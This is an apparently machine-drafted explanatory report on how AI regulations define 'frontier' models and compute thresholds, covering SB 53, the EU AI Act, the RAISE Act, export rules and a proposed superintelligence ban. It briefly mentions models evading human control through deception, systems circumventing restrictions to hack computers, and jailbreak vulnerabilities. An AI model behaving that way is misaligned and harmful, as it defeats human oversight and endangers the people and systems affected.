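# Terms that engineers, lawyers and policymakers read differently in AI regulation

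## The rules, their readers and the technical basics

Since 2023, governments have written rules for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and the companies that build these models have made public promises about them. The scope of these rules and promises depends on a few technical words, including "frontier", "open source", "model weights" and "deployment", or on a count of arithmetic operations. Policymakers write the rules, lawyers apply them and engineers build the models, and the three groups often read the same word differently. The difference can determine, for instance, whether a company must publish a safety report or whether it may send a file abroad.

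Engineers, lawyers and policymakers can read the phrase "trained with more than 10^26 FLOPS" differently. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step on decimal-type numbers, and American lawmakers have used 10^26 of them as a threshold more than once. Suppose a company uses 9 × 10^25 operations to build a model and, over the next year, another 2 × 10^25 to teach it to write better code. An engineer there would probably give 9 × 10^25 as the model's figure, and might add that "FLOPS" with a capital S normally means operations per second, which is a speed. The company's lawyer would use the legal definition. California's includes the later training, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an explainer on the state's 2025 law on frontier AI. The total is therefore 1.1 × 10^26, and the model is over the threshold. Someone who helped write the law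 may consider both totals irrelevant, because legislators chose the number to catch models that could do catastrophic harm and neither total shows whether this model could.

### What a model is and how companies make one

A model is a large mathematical function that turns numbers into other numbers. Engineers choose the function's general form, called the architecture, and training sets the numbers inside it, called the parameters. The simplest building block is a layer that computes y = Wx + b, where x is the list of incoming numbers and y the list of outgoing ones. If both lists have 1,000 entries, the grid W holds a million numbers, the weights, and b holds another 1,000, the biases. Weights then make up 99.9 per cent of the parameters, and in conversation people use "weights" and "parameters" interchangeably. Large language models have billions of parameters, often hundreds of billions.

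Pre-training is the long first stage of training. For a language model, engineers start from random parameters and feed in text cut into short pieces called tokens. At each point the model gives a probability for every token that could come next. A program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, computes a number L that measures the error, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce L. The update is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for all the parameters, ∇L for the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η for a small step size. Companies repeat this over trillions of tokens, on thousands of chips, for weeks or months.

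Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually for a narrower purpose such as answering medical questions. It can use the same update rule as pre-training. Engineers change the data and the step size, and sometimes freeze some of the parameters, but nothing in the arithmetic marks where pre-training stops. In distillation, engineers train a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. This does not require copying any weights, and the smaller model can end up more capable than the number of operations used to train it would suggest.

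A licence is a permission. The company that holds the rights in a model uses one to tell others what they may do with it. Access to the files is a separate matter, and anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, whatever its licence says. Export officials use the same word for a government's permission to send a controlled item abroad, so a chipmaker can hold every licence it needs for a design and still need an export licence to ship the chip abroad.

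Regulators also distinguish an AI model from an AI system, but the boundary is unclear. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and screened 896 academic papers. It found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, and 43 of "AI model" and related terms. It proposes that a model consists of trained parameters and architecture, and that a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs.

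The cases they collect show why this matters. In a Chinese prosecution over an app called AlienChat, the court blamed the app's developers for obscene output, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because parts of the app outside the model had elicited it. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train GPT-3.5. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, though the data may well have left traces in the model.

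### How each group settles a meaning

Engineers use a word to mean what their colleagues mean by it. A loose term does little harm as long as everybody in the room knows which number it stands for. Usage drifts as methods change. Laboratories still use the word "model", although Sun and colleagues point out that it used to mean a representation of something outside itself, and that it is hard to say what a current language model is a model of, especially after fine-tuning.

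Lawyers start with a law's definition of a term, which overrides the ordinary meaning even when the result is odd. If the definition is vague, they turn to the surrounding provisions and then to the law's purpose. They soon have to do this with the European Union's AI Act. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, quote the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, which must show "significant generality" and be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". The definition sets no minimum number of tasks and no test of competence. EU courts give purpose considerable weight in such cases, while American judges have lately kept closer to the text.

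American lawyers also ask who wrote the definition. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that an agency can clarify a legislature's definition but generally can't override it. Agencies can revise their own definitions much faster than Congress can amend a statute, so Congress often writes a broad definition and leaves the detail to agencies. That arrangement became less secure in 2024, when the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, the practice by which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

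Policymakers read a term in light of the rule's aim. They worry about harm, and they use a model's ability as a proxy for harm and its training operations as a proxy for ability, so the number in the statute measures their concern only indirectly. The drafts of SB 1047, a Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, show the difficulty this causes. The version that the state Senate passed in May covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also any model that one could reasonably expect to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. The drafters wanted to keep covering later models that reach the same ability with less training. By the final version they had dropped this test and added a floor of $100 million in training cost, which would have taken models out of the bill's scope as computing got cheaper. The May version would have covered a model trained in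 2026 with 5 × 10^25 operations that was as able as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26, but the final version would not have.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 identified the models it covered in two ways. Its broad definition of a "dual-use foundation model" included models that performed well at dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to do so. For the reporting duties, the order used only a count of computing operations until the Commerce Department could write something better. An engineer can check that count before training begins, but applying the broad definition requires a judgement about risk.

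Politicians can also change a word. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" in federal use, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an era of "Super Intelligence". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. Researchers had long used "superintelligence" only for a machine far beyond human ability. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, published an export rule in November, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), that uses "SI" for the chips officials used to call AI chips and notes the substitution in a footnote.

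### The main texts and their force

Binding law creates duties that a court or a regulator can enforce. Guidance is an authority's published view of what the binding law means. Departing from guidance does not in itself break the law, but a company that does so will have to defend its position to the authority that wrote it. A voluntary text is a promise, and the main penalty for breaking it is damage to the company's reputation, unless a law makes the promise enforceable.

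| Text | Kind | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Binding EU regulation | In force; duties for general-purpose models apply since 2 August 2025; amendments in force since 27 July 2026 |
| The Commission's 2025 Guidelines | Guidance | Current since July 2025; not binding |
| California SB 53 | Binding state statute | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding state statute | Governor signed the final text on 27 March 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
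| US Executive Order 14110 | Binding on federal agencies | President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
| January 2025 US export rule on chips and model weights | Binding federal regulation | Commerce never enforced it and rescinded it on 19 November 2026 |
| 2024 Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Voluntary | Still a promise by the signatory companies |
| Companies' own safety frameworks | Voluntary in origin | Companies revise them; California now requires them of large developers |

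The AI Act dates in this report come from the law firms Cooley and White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. In its 2025 Guidelines, the European Commission explains how it interprets the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

New York's RAISE Act has two versions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first in December 2025 but complained in a memorandum that it placed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and she signed them in March 2026. The duties begin on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk. The amendment also changed who counts as a large developer. The earlier test, which commentary from 2025 describes, was based on spending on computing. The final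 version uses California's test of more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

New York's and California's frontier AI laws are now similar, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes, but they could diverge again. New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the state's Act, while California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions, which the legislature must adopt.

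The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) put the weights of the most advanced models under export control for the first time, in category 4E091, and gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department said in a press release that it would not enforce the rule. Commerce "announced" a rescission in the web version of the release but "initiated" one in the PDF.

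A year later, lawyers at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect because Commerce had not taken the steps needed to withdraw it. They also concluded that the press release was itself a "rule", which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Commerce disagreed, arguing that it had only told the public how it meant to use its discretion. Commerce formally rescinded the original rule in its November 2026 export rule, which removed category 4E091 and kept a few other provisions, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. For eighteen months, an engineer who followed the news would have said the rule had been withdrawn, while a careful lawyer would have said it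 was still law but not enforced.

Terms can also move from voluntary texts into law. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised, among other things, to publish frameworks for judging and limiting severe risks from their models. California now requires large frontier developers to publish such a framework. According to Davis Polk's summary, New York will require them to implement, publish and adhere to theirs. A phrase that a company's staff wrote loosely for a blog post may therefore become a legal duty.

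In much of the rest of the world, the definitions appear in non-binding texts. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions (counting the EU as one) that host no developer of frontier models, and found only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. Definitions were concentrated in guidance and strategy papers, where vague wording has the least consequence for its author.

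### Five sources of divergence

The clashes between readers of these texts mostly go back to one of five causes.

- *An everyday word given a legal sense.* For years the Bureau of Industry and Security held that a foreigner who ran software on an American server, without downloading it, had received no "export", as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.
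- *A quantity with no counting rule.* Executive Order 14110 set a limit on the operations "used" to train a model and left open whether failed runs and experiments belong in the total.
- *A line drawn across a continuous process.* Under the final SB 1047, fine-tuning a covered model could create a new covered model at 3 × 10^25 operations but not at 2.9 × 10^25, though an engineer would see almost no difference between the two runs.
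- *A relative word tied to a fixed number.* "Frontier" suggests the best models of the day, while California's threshold stays at 10^26 operations until the legislature votes to change it.
- *A word borrowed from another field.* "Open source" comes from software, where the source is text that a programmer can read and edit; a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody wrote.

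## Deciding which models a "frontier" rule covers

In ordinary use, "frontier" refers to the most capable models of the moment. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which advised Governor Newsom after he vetoed SB 1047, used the word this way. It defined frontier models as the most capable foundation models (general models that other companies can adapt to many uses). It listed eight examples from March 2025, including OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok-3, and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

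California enacted SB 53 about three months after that report came out. The law draws on the report's principles but defines "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's latest models were below that threshold in October 2025. Singer had been a lead writer of the expert report. R1 therefore does not count as a frontier model under the state's law, although the experts who advised the state considered it one.

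The two meanings cover increasingly different sets of models over time. Under a relative definition, a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations in 2025 leaves the class once clearly better models appear, although nobody has changed it. It stays in the class under California's definition, even if a phone can run something better by 2030. Which result is preferable depends on the rule's purpose. If the aim is to make someone closely examine abilities that no earlier model had, old models can safely drop out. If the worry is that a model could help an amateur build a weapon, a relative test stops covering the model when a better one appears, even though it is about as dangerous as before.

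In *A Frugal AI Framework for India*, Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues (2026) found no single agreed definition of "frontier". Some of the definitions they collected compare a model's ability with that of today's best models, some also require a severe danger to public safety, and governments tend to count the operations used in training. They also note that some critics regard the term as hype that distracts from harms AI already causes.

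### The definitions side by side

| Text | Term | Test | Who can change the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Frontier AI | General-purpose, and at least as capable as the most advanced models | No authority; each signatory applies it |
| Executive Order 14110, revoked | Dual-use foundation model | Broad definition: size, generality and high performance at dangerous tasks. Reporting duties: more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Commerce Department, for the reporting duties |
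| EU AI Act | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | High-impact capabilities (presumption above 10^25 operations), or a Commission decision | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | Frontier model | Foundation model, and more than 10^26 operations | State legislature |
| New York RAISE Act, final text | Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | State legislature; the Department of Financial Services can make rules under the Act |

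The Seoul definition is the only one of the five that depends entirely on comparison with other models. As Ravindran and colleagues report it, the term covers highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models". Read strictly, this could mean that when one laboratory is clearly ahead, only its model is covered and the other signatories have promised nothing about theirs. The sensible reading is "among the most advanced", but then each company has to decide how far behind the leader its newest model can be before the promise no longer covers it.

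Executive Order 14110's broad definition, which *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* quotes in full, covered only models that met all its conditions. A model had to have broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters and uses across a wide range of contexts. It also had to be capable at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. Safeguards that blocked users from these abilities did not exempt a model. A model with 8 billion parameters was outside the definition, however dangerous, because it was too small.

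Whether a rule covers a model depends on the rule's other wording as well as its compute threshold. The order set a lower threshold for biological models, so its reporting duties would have covered a model trained only on protein sequences with 5 × 10^23 operations. SB 53 would not cover that model even if its training used a thousand times as many operations, because a foundation model under that law must be trained on a "broad data set."

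### The AI Act's two layers

The AI Act has a class for general-purpose models and, within it, a smaller class for those with systemic risk. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate their models, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

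The Act's definition of a general-purpose model sets no numerical threshold, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply one. Under them, a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, as text or audio, or make images or video from text. The Commission started from a recital in the Act (an explanatory passage ahead of the binding articles) that associates generality with at least a billion parameters, and chose the amount of computing companies typically use to train a model of that size on a lot of data. It had proposed a different figure during its consultation, but changed it because the known models below 10^23 came from academic groups and research non-profits, which it did not consider representative of the models the Act should cover.

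The criterion is only indicative. If a model meets it but can competently do only a narrow set of tasks, it is not a general-purpose model. A model below the line that does turn out to be general is one. The Commission works through a series of examples, including these:

| Model | Training operations | Does it meet the criterion? | Is it general-purpose? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text model trained on a broad range of language | 10^24 | Yes | Likely |
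| Text model with narrow abilities | 10^22 | No | No |
| Speech transcriber | 10^24 | Yes | No, if it can only transcribe |
| Music generator that sings lyrics | 10^24 | Yes | No, if it can only make music |
| Chess or video-game player | 10^24 | No | No |
| Weather model | 10^24 | No | No |

Someone who checks only the criterion will mistakenly put the transcription model in the class, because it produces text and was trained with ten times the required operations. The Commission's examples also contain a small error that an engineer would notice. The Commission treats a model that sharpens images as meeting the criterion because it generates images, but the criterion covers images only when the model makes them from text. The Commission still correctly excludes the model, because sharpening is a narrow task.

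A general-purpose model enters the smaller class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", or if the Commission designates it after finding equivalent capabilities or impact. For designation, the Commission considers factors listed in an annex to the Act, including the size of the training data, results on standard tests and the number of business users.

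The figure of 10^25 operations belongs to the first route. Above it, the Act creates a rebuttable presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities, so the provider has the extra duties unless it persuades the Commission otherwise. Although the presumption is fixed, the European Commission expects the level that counts as "most advanced" to change as capabilities increase.

For example, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations may have been among the best when it appeared but now be well behind. It is still presumed to have high-impact capabilities, though its provider has a fair argument that it is no longer among the most advanced. Another model may have taken only 8 × 10^24 operations and perform as well as the leaders. The presumption does not apply to it, but it has high-impact capabilities, and its provider's duties begin as soon as it does. At present only the compute figures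 trigger the duty to notify the Commission, so this provider could owe the heavier duties without having crossed a threshold that would have warned it. A company with an unusually efficient model should therefore compare its performance with that of the current leaders as well as checking its compute.

### How to read a scope definition

Four checks will settle most questions about whether one of these rules covers a model.

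1. Find the defined term, and then the defined terms inside it. SB 53's "frontier model" contains "foundation model", which has three conditions of its own.
2. Find what the test measures: training compute, capability, cost, revenue or some mixture. Note whether it measures the model or the company.
3. Look at how the text joins the tests. With "and", each added test makes the class smaller. With "or", each one makes it larger.
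4. Find out who can change the test, and whether they have done so since the version in front of you.

SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training takes more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" (the next section covers how to count them). Integer operations are arithmetic on whole numbers. A company that counted only floating-point operations, because the usual unit is the FLOP, would undercount.

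The law defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has started training a model and intends to use that much computing. An engineer halfway through a run planned at 2 × 10^26 operations might say, perhaps correctly, that the company does not have a frontier model yet, but the company has been a frontier developer since the run began. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, was above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Most of the law's requirements apply only to large frontier developers, according to Singer and Phillips-Robins. All frontier developers must publish basic information about a new model, such as its intended uses and terms of service. Large ones must also explain how they complied with their safety frameworks and include the results of their catastrophic risk assessments.

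Some invented companies show where the lines fall:

- A start-up with $40 million in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It is a frontier developer, but not a large one.
- A group with $3 billion in revenue then buys control of the start-up. The group is now an affiliate, its revenue counts, and the start-up is a large frontier developer. A rich investor with a minority stake and no control would not have had this effect.
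- Another frontier developer earns $400 million in 2026 and $1.5 billion in 2027. It becomes large in January 2028, because the test looks at the year before.
- A bank with $20 billion in revenue fine-tunes small models for its call centres. It is neither kind of developer.

Revenue is a weak sign of what a model can do. Bommasani and colleagues had cautioned against ordinary company-level measures because small firms can build influential and potentially risky models (DeepSeek was their example) and because such measures also cover big companies from other industries that are only trying AI out. SB 53's "and" deals with the second problem, as the bank example shows, but not the first, so a small company with a very capable model has only the lighter duties.

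Even people who follow these laws closely can misread "and" as "or". Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes New York's 2025 RAISE bill as covering models above 10^26 operations and also models with training costs of about $100 million. The bill that the legislature passed required both more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. A model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations at a cost of $150 million would be covered under the first reading but not the second. The commentary also mentions smaller models costing at least $5 million, which in the bill were models that a company had distilled from a model already covered. The final Act instead uses the revenue test to decide who is a large developer, but older summaries of the bill are still easy to find.

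The same commentary describes a Michigan proposal, House Bill 4668, that sets no compute threshold. It would cover a company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on any single model. A finance department could apply that test without an engineer's help, although it would still have to decide which spending counts.

The fourth check matters because the power to update thresholds differs so much between the EU and California. The European Commission can adjust the Act's thresholds and add benchmarks through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that doesn't require reopening the Act. In California only the legislature can make such changes, and the yearly reports meant to guide it begin in 2027. Reason Foundation estimates that training methods double in efficiency roughly every 16 months. If that continues, an ability that takes 10^26 operations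 today will take about 1.25 × 10^25 in four years and fall below 10^25 a few months later. An unchanged California threshold would miss such a model while still covering older ones that are no better.

However, companies also train larger models rather than only saving the difference, so a fixed threshold gradually covers models that are far from the best. Without an update, it would include some models it shouldn't while missing others it should cover.

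Because of problems like these, Bommasani and colleagues concluded that compute should not be used alone, and works best, if at all, as an easy first filter. They did not think the alternatives were ready to replace it. A developer knows the approximate operation count before training, the results of capability tests only after training, and the effect on the public only after release. A duty about training itself is therefore hard to base on facts that emerge months later. However, outsiders can sometimes repeat a capability test, while checking a compute figure may require the developer's computing records.

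### Which models are over each line

Most laboratories do not publish the training compute of their leading models, so outsiders estimate it. In October 2025 Singer and Phillips-Robins reported estimates that only a few models, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, exceeded 10^26, and they expected other big laboratories to follow soon. These laboratories have released several generations of models since, so the number is almost certainly higher now. By these estimates, the class was narrow when Newsom signed the law.

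Besides DeepSeek's models, Schwab and colleagues place those of the French company Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere under 10^26, based on third-party estimates as of 30 July 2026. Using California's threshold as their test, they conclude that France and Canada host no frontier developer. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe frontier models as those at or near the state of the art. By the 10^26 test, DeepSeek would not have been a frontier developer in October 2025, though its R1 was on the Californian experts' list.

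A model trained with fewer operations than the threshold is not necessarily safer. Singer and Phillips-Robins cite tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found DeepSeek's models far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. That vulnerability depends on how DeepSeek trained and protected its models, which an operation count does not measure.

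The gap between the European and American figures affects which duties a provider has. Meta stated that it pre-trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model of 2024, with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the EU's figure but well under half of California's. A provider placing such a model on the European market today would start under the presumption of systemic risk, with duties to evaluate it and report serious incidents. In California, that model alone would not make the company a frontier developer.

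South Korea is close to the American position. Its Framework Act on AI leaves the compute figure to a decree, and the 2026 Enforcement Decree sets it at 10^26 operations, so a model with 3.8 × 10^25 is below it. The Act may still cover such a model, though. Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, only the EU and South Korea combine a written description with a quantitative trigger and a power to designate models, and South Korea also considers the context in which people use a system. In fifteen of the seventeen jurisdictions that have any definition, a provider must judge from a description alone whether its model fits.

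### A ban on "precursors" of superintelligence

A bill in the US Congress compares AI systems with people, rather than comparing them with other models or counting operations. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and it has not become law. The sponsors' summary, published by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders as *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that a developer could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The penalties go up to 20 years in prison.

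A system can meet this definition by matching people, which is a much lower bar than researchers set for "superintelligence" and lower than the bill's publicity suggests. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, described the bill's target as "machines humans cannot control". The summary's first definition would cover a system that matched people at most office tasks, even if humans could control it.

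A second term widens the scope further. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of them. One is an ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process of artificial intelligence research and development", and another concerns circumventing restrictions to hack into computers.

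Reason argues that today's models already have these traits, by the sponsors' own account. Their September press release described current models as able to bypass restrictions to hack into computers and to "automate research to build smarter AI". The article also cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI used in research. Whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but the text says "automate or greatly accelerate", so automation alone is enough.

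A defender of the bill could read "automate" narrowly. An engineer might say that a model automates research only when it can run the whole process without people, which is a higher bar than writing most of the code. The quoted text does not settle how much of the process a system must take over. The defender could also answer that the bill is meant to reach today's AI, since it would pause advanced development until federal safety rules are in place, as Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported. But the pause is temporary and the ban on precursor traits is separate, so a system with such a trait would remain unlawful after the new rules arrived, unless Congress or the final text provided otherwise.

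The bill also uses the word "possess", so if an open-weight model showed one of the traits, a person who had merely downloaded it would be holding a banned system. *Reason* notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A user cannot check for such a trait by reading a number off a data sheet. Casar has since called for a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. The present bill uses that phrase once and does not define it.

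## Counting the compute used to train a model

Two careful people can count the operations used to train the same model and reach totals that differ by a factor of ten or more. They may confuse a total with a speed, take a chip's speed from the wrong row of its data sheet, or disagree about which work to count. An operation count is therefore harder to apply than it looks, even though, unlike a phrase such as "could lead to", it is a number that the company that trained the model can calculate.

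### A total and a speed

The AI Act's threshold is a total, which the official wording on the European Commission's *Article 51* page describes as a cumulative amount of computation "measured in floating point operations".

Some published summaries describe training compute as a speed instead of a total. The law firm WilmerHale's client note *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) defines it as the "cumulative number of floating point operations per second", which can't be right, since speeds don't add up over time. The trade site PYMNTS's *European Commission Provides Guidelines for Complying With AI Act* (2025) describes a model trained with 10^24 "floating-point operations per second", where the Commission wrote FLOP. Another law firm, Pinsent Masons, calls FLOPS "a measure of computing power", though it also correctly quotes the Act's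 definition of a single operation. Other lawyers get the unit right. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), which discusses how to sort AI models, treats FLOPs as a total throughout.

FLOPs, a count of operations, is easily confused with FLOPS, a speed, because the spellings differ only in the case of one letter. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide for engineers, says the technical literature uses the spellings almost interchangeably. NVIDIA also mixes them in its data sheet for the H100, a chip widely used for training, which gives the speed of one version as "34 teraFLOPS" and of another, in the same row, as "30 teraFLOPs". Drafters can avoid the problem by writing FLOP for the count and FLOP/s for the speed.

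The total number of operations is the computing speed multiplied by the running time. A cluster running at 10^20 FLOP/s reaches the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in 28 hours and 10^26 in about 11.6 days. A compliance officer who misreads the threshold as 10^25 operations per second would see that the cluster is 100,000 times slower and wrongly conclude that the company cannot reach it. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP/s would cover nobody, because reaching that speed would take about ten billion H100s running at full capacity.

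Some rules use speed instead of total operations, which is another reason to check the unit. Executive Order 14110 required reporting for large clusters with fast networking and a speed of 10^20 operations per second (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Its reporting threshold for models was a total of 10^26 operations. A lawyer who took both numbers for the same kind of quantity would think the second threshold was a million times higher than the first.

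Proposals for international treaties also limit both total operations and speed. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, four of which specify thresholds. The proposal it lists under Miotti's name would prohibit training above 10^27 operations and clusters above 10^19 FLOP/s. The one under Aguirre's name has the same limit on operations but allows clusters up to 10^20 FLOP/s. A developer running at the maximum speed would take 10^8 seconds, or more than three years, to reach the limit on operations under Miotti's proposal and 116 days under Aguirre's. The speed limit therefore determines how much warning inspectors get before a developer could exceed the limit on operations.

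### Counting from the hardware

The annex to the Commission's 2025 Guidelines contains the most detailed official instructions for the count. The European Commission lets providers use any method that meets its accuracy standard, and describes two. The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds they ran, H the peak theoretical speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U the utilisation, the average share of that peak the chips achieved. If the number of chips changed during training, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

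One of the Commission's examples is Model H, a language model with a billion parameters. The developer used 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, so N × L, the total chip time in seconds, is 370,000 × 3,600, or about 1.33 × 10^9. The Commission takes H, the peak performance of each chip, as 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s and assumes a utilisation of 50 per cent. Multiplying these gives 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP (the annex prints 6.5), well above the 10^23 that the Commission treats as a sign of a general-purpose model.

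The 989 depends on numerical precision, which is the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. An H100 is much faster with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones, and NVIDIA lists a separate speed for each format. Some of the listed speeds also assume sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip zeros arranged in a certain pattern and doubles the figure on paper. Ordinary training runs rarely benefit from it. The choice of row moves Model H a long way:

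| Speed taken from the data sheet | H, in trillion FLOP/s | Result for Model H |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32-bit (FP32) | 67 | 4.5 × 10^22 |
| 16-bit (BF16), without sparsity | 989 | 6.6 × 10^23 |
| 16-bit (BF16), as listed, with sparsity | 1,979 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 8-bit (FP8), as listed, with sparsity | 3,958 | 2.6 × 10^24 |

For the same chips over the same hours, the lowest result is below 10^23 and the highest is almost sixty times as large. The Commission's figure of 989 is half of the listed BF16 speed, which is right for a run in that format. Readers who check the data sheet may be misled, because it also lists 989 for another format, TF32, where the figure includes sparsity.

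The Commission also tells providers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision, so an 8-bit multiplication adds one to the total, just as a 32-bit multiplication does. If a company trains the same model on the same text in 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, the run does the same number of operations in roughly half the time. L halves, H doubles and C stays the same, provided that H is the speed for the format the company used. The rule can be misread as permission to use the speed listed for any format on the data sheet, but the speed for a different format would give the wrong C.

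Runs often mix formats. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (2025), the draft that it published for comment in April of that year, told providers to average H across formats as well as across types of chip. The final annex mentions only types of chip. Averaging by format still seems the sensible practice: if an H100 spends 60 per cent of its time on BF16 and 40 per cent on FP8, both without sparsity, H is about 1,385 trillion. (Notes on the draft are still online. It set the general-purpose line at 10^22, and the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) sets the two versions side by side.)

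Utilisation is harder to determine than speed. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on two models for legal and other professional work, applies the Commission's formula to each training stage, using values measured on the smaller model. Utilisation was 85 per cent in continued pre-training, where long sequences keep the chips busy, and 66 per cent in training on pairs of better and worse answers. It was 35 and 56 per cent in two stages of reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores given to its own attempts. The larger model's training compute came to 4.6 × 10^23 floating-point operations, about 2.2 times what a flat assumption of 30 per cent would have given. The measurements were noisy, with an uncertainty of 16.5 percentage points either way on the 35 per cent figure.

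*Thomson* also calculates the total at 100 per cent utilisation, which comes to 7.1 × 10^23. The true total for those chips and hours cannot be higher, so any company can use this calculation as a check. If the result is well below the threshold, nobody needs to argue about utilisation.

### Counting from the model

The architecture method ignores the chips and counts the arithmetic that the model requires. For large language models of the ordinary dense kind, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, the Commission gives a shortcut:

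C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. In the forward pass, where the model makes its prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, for about 2P operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many, bringing the total to about 6P per token.

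Two of the Commission's examples show why it prefers this product to a simple parameter count. Model A has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22. Model C is much smaller, with 600 million parameters, but its 36 trillion training tokens bring its total above 10^23, to 1.3 × 10^23.

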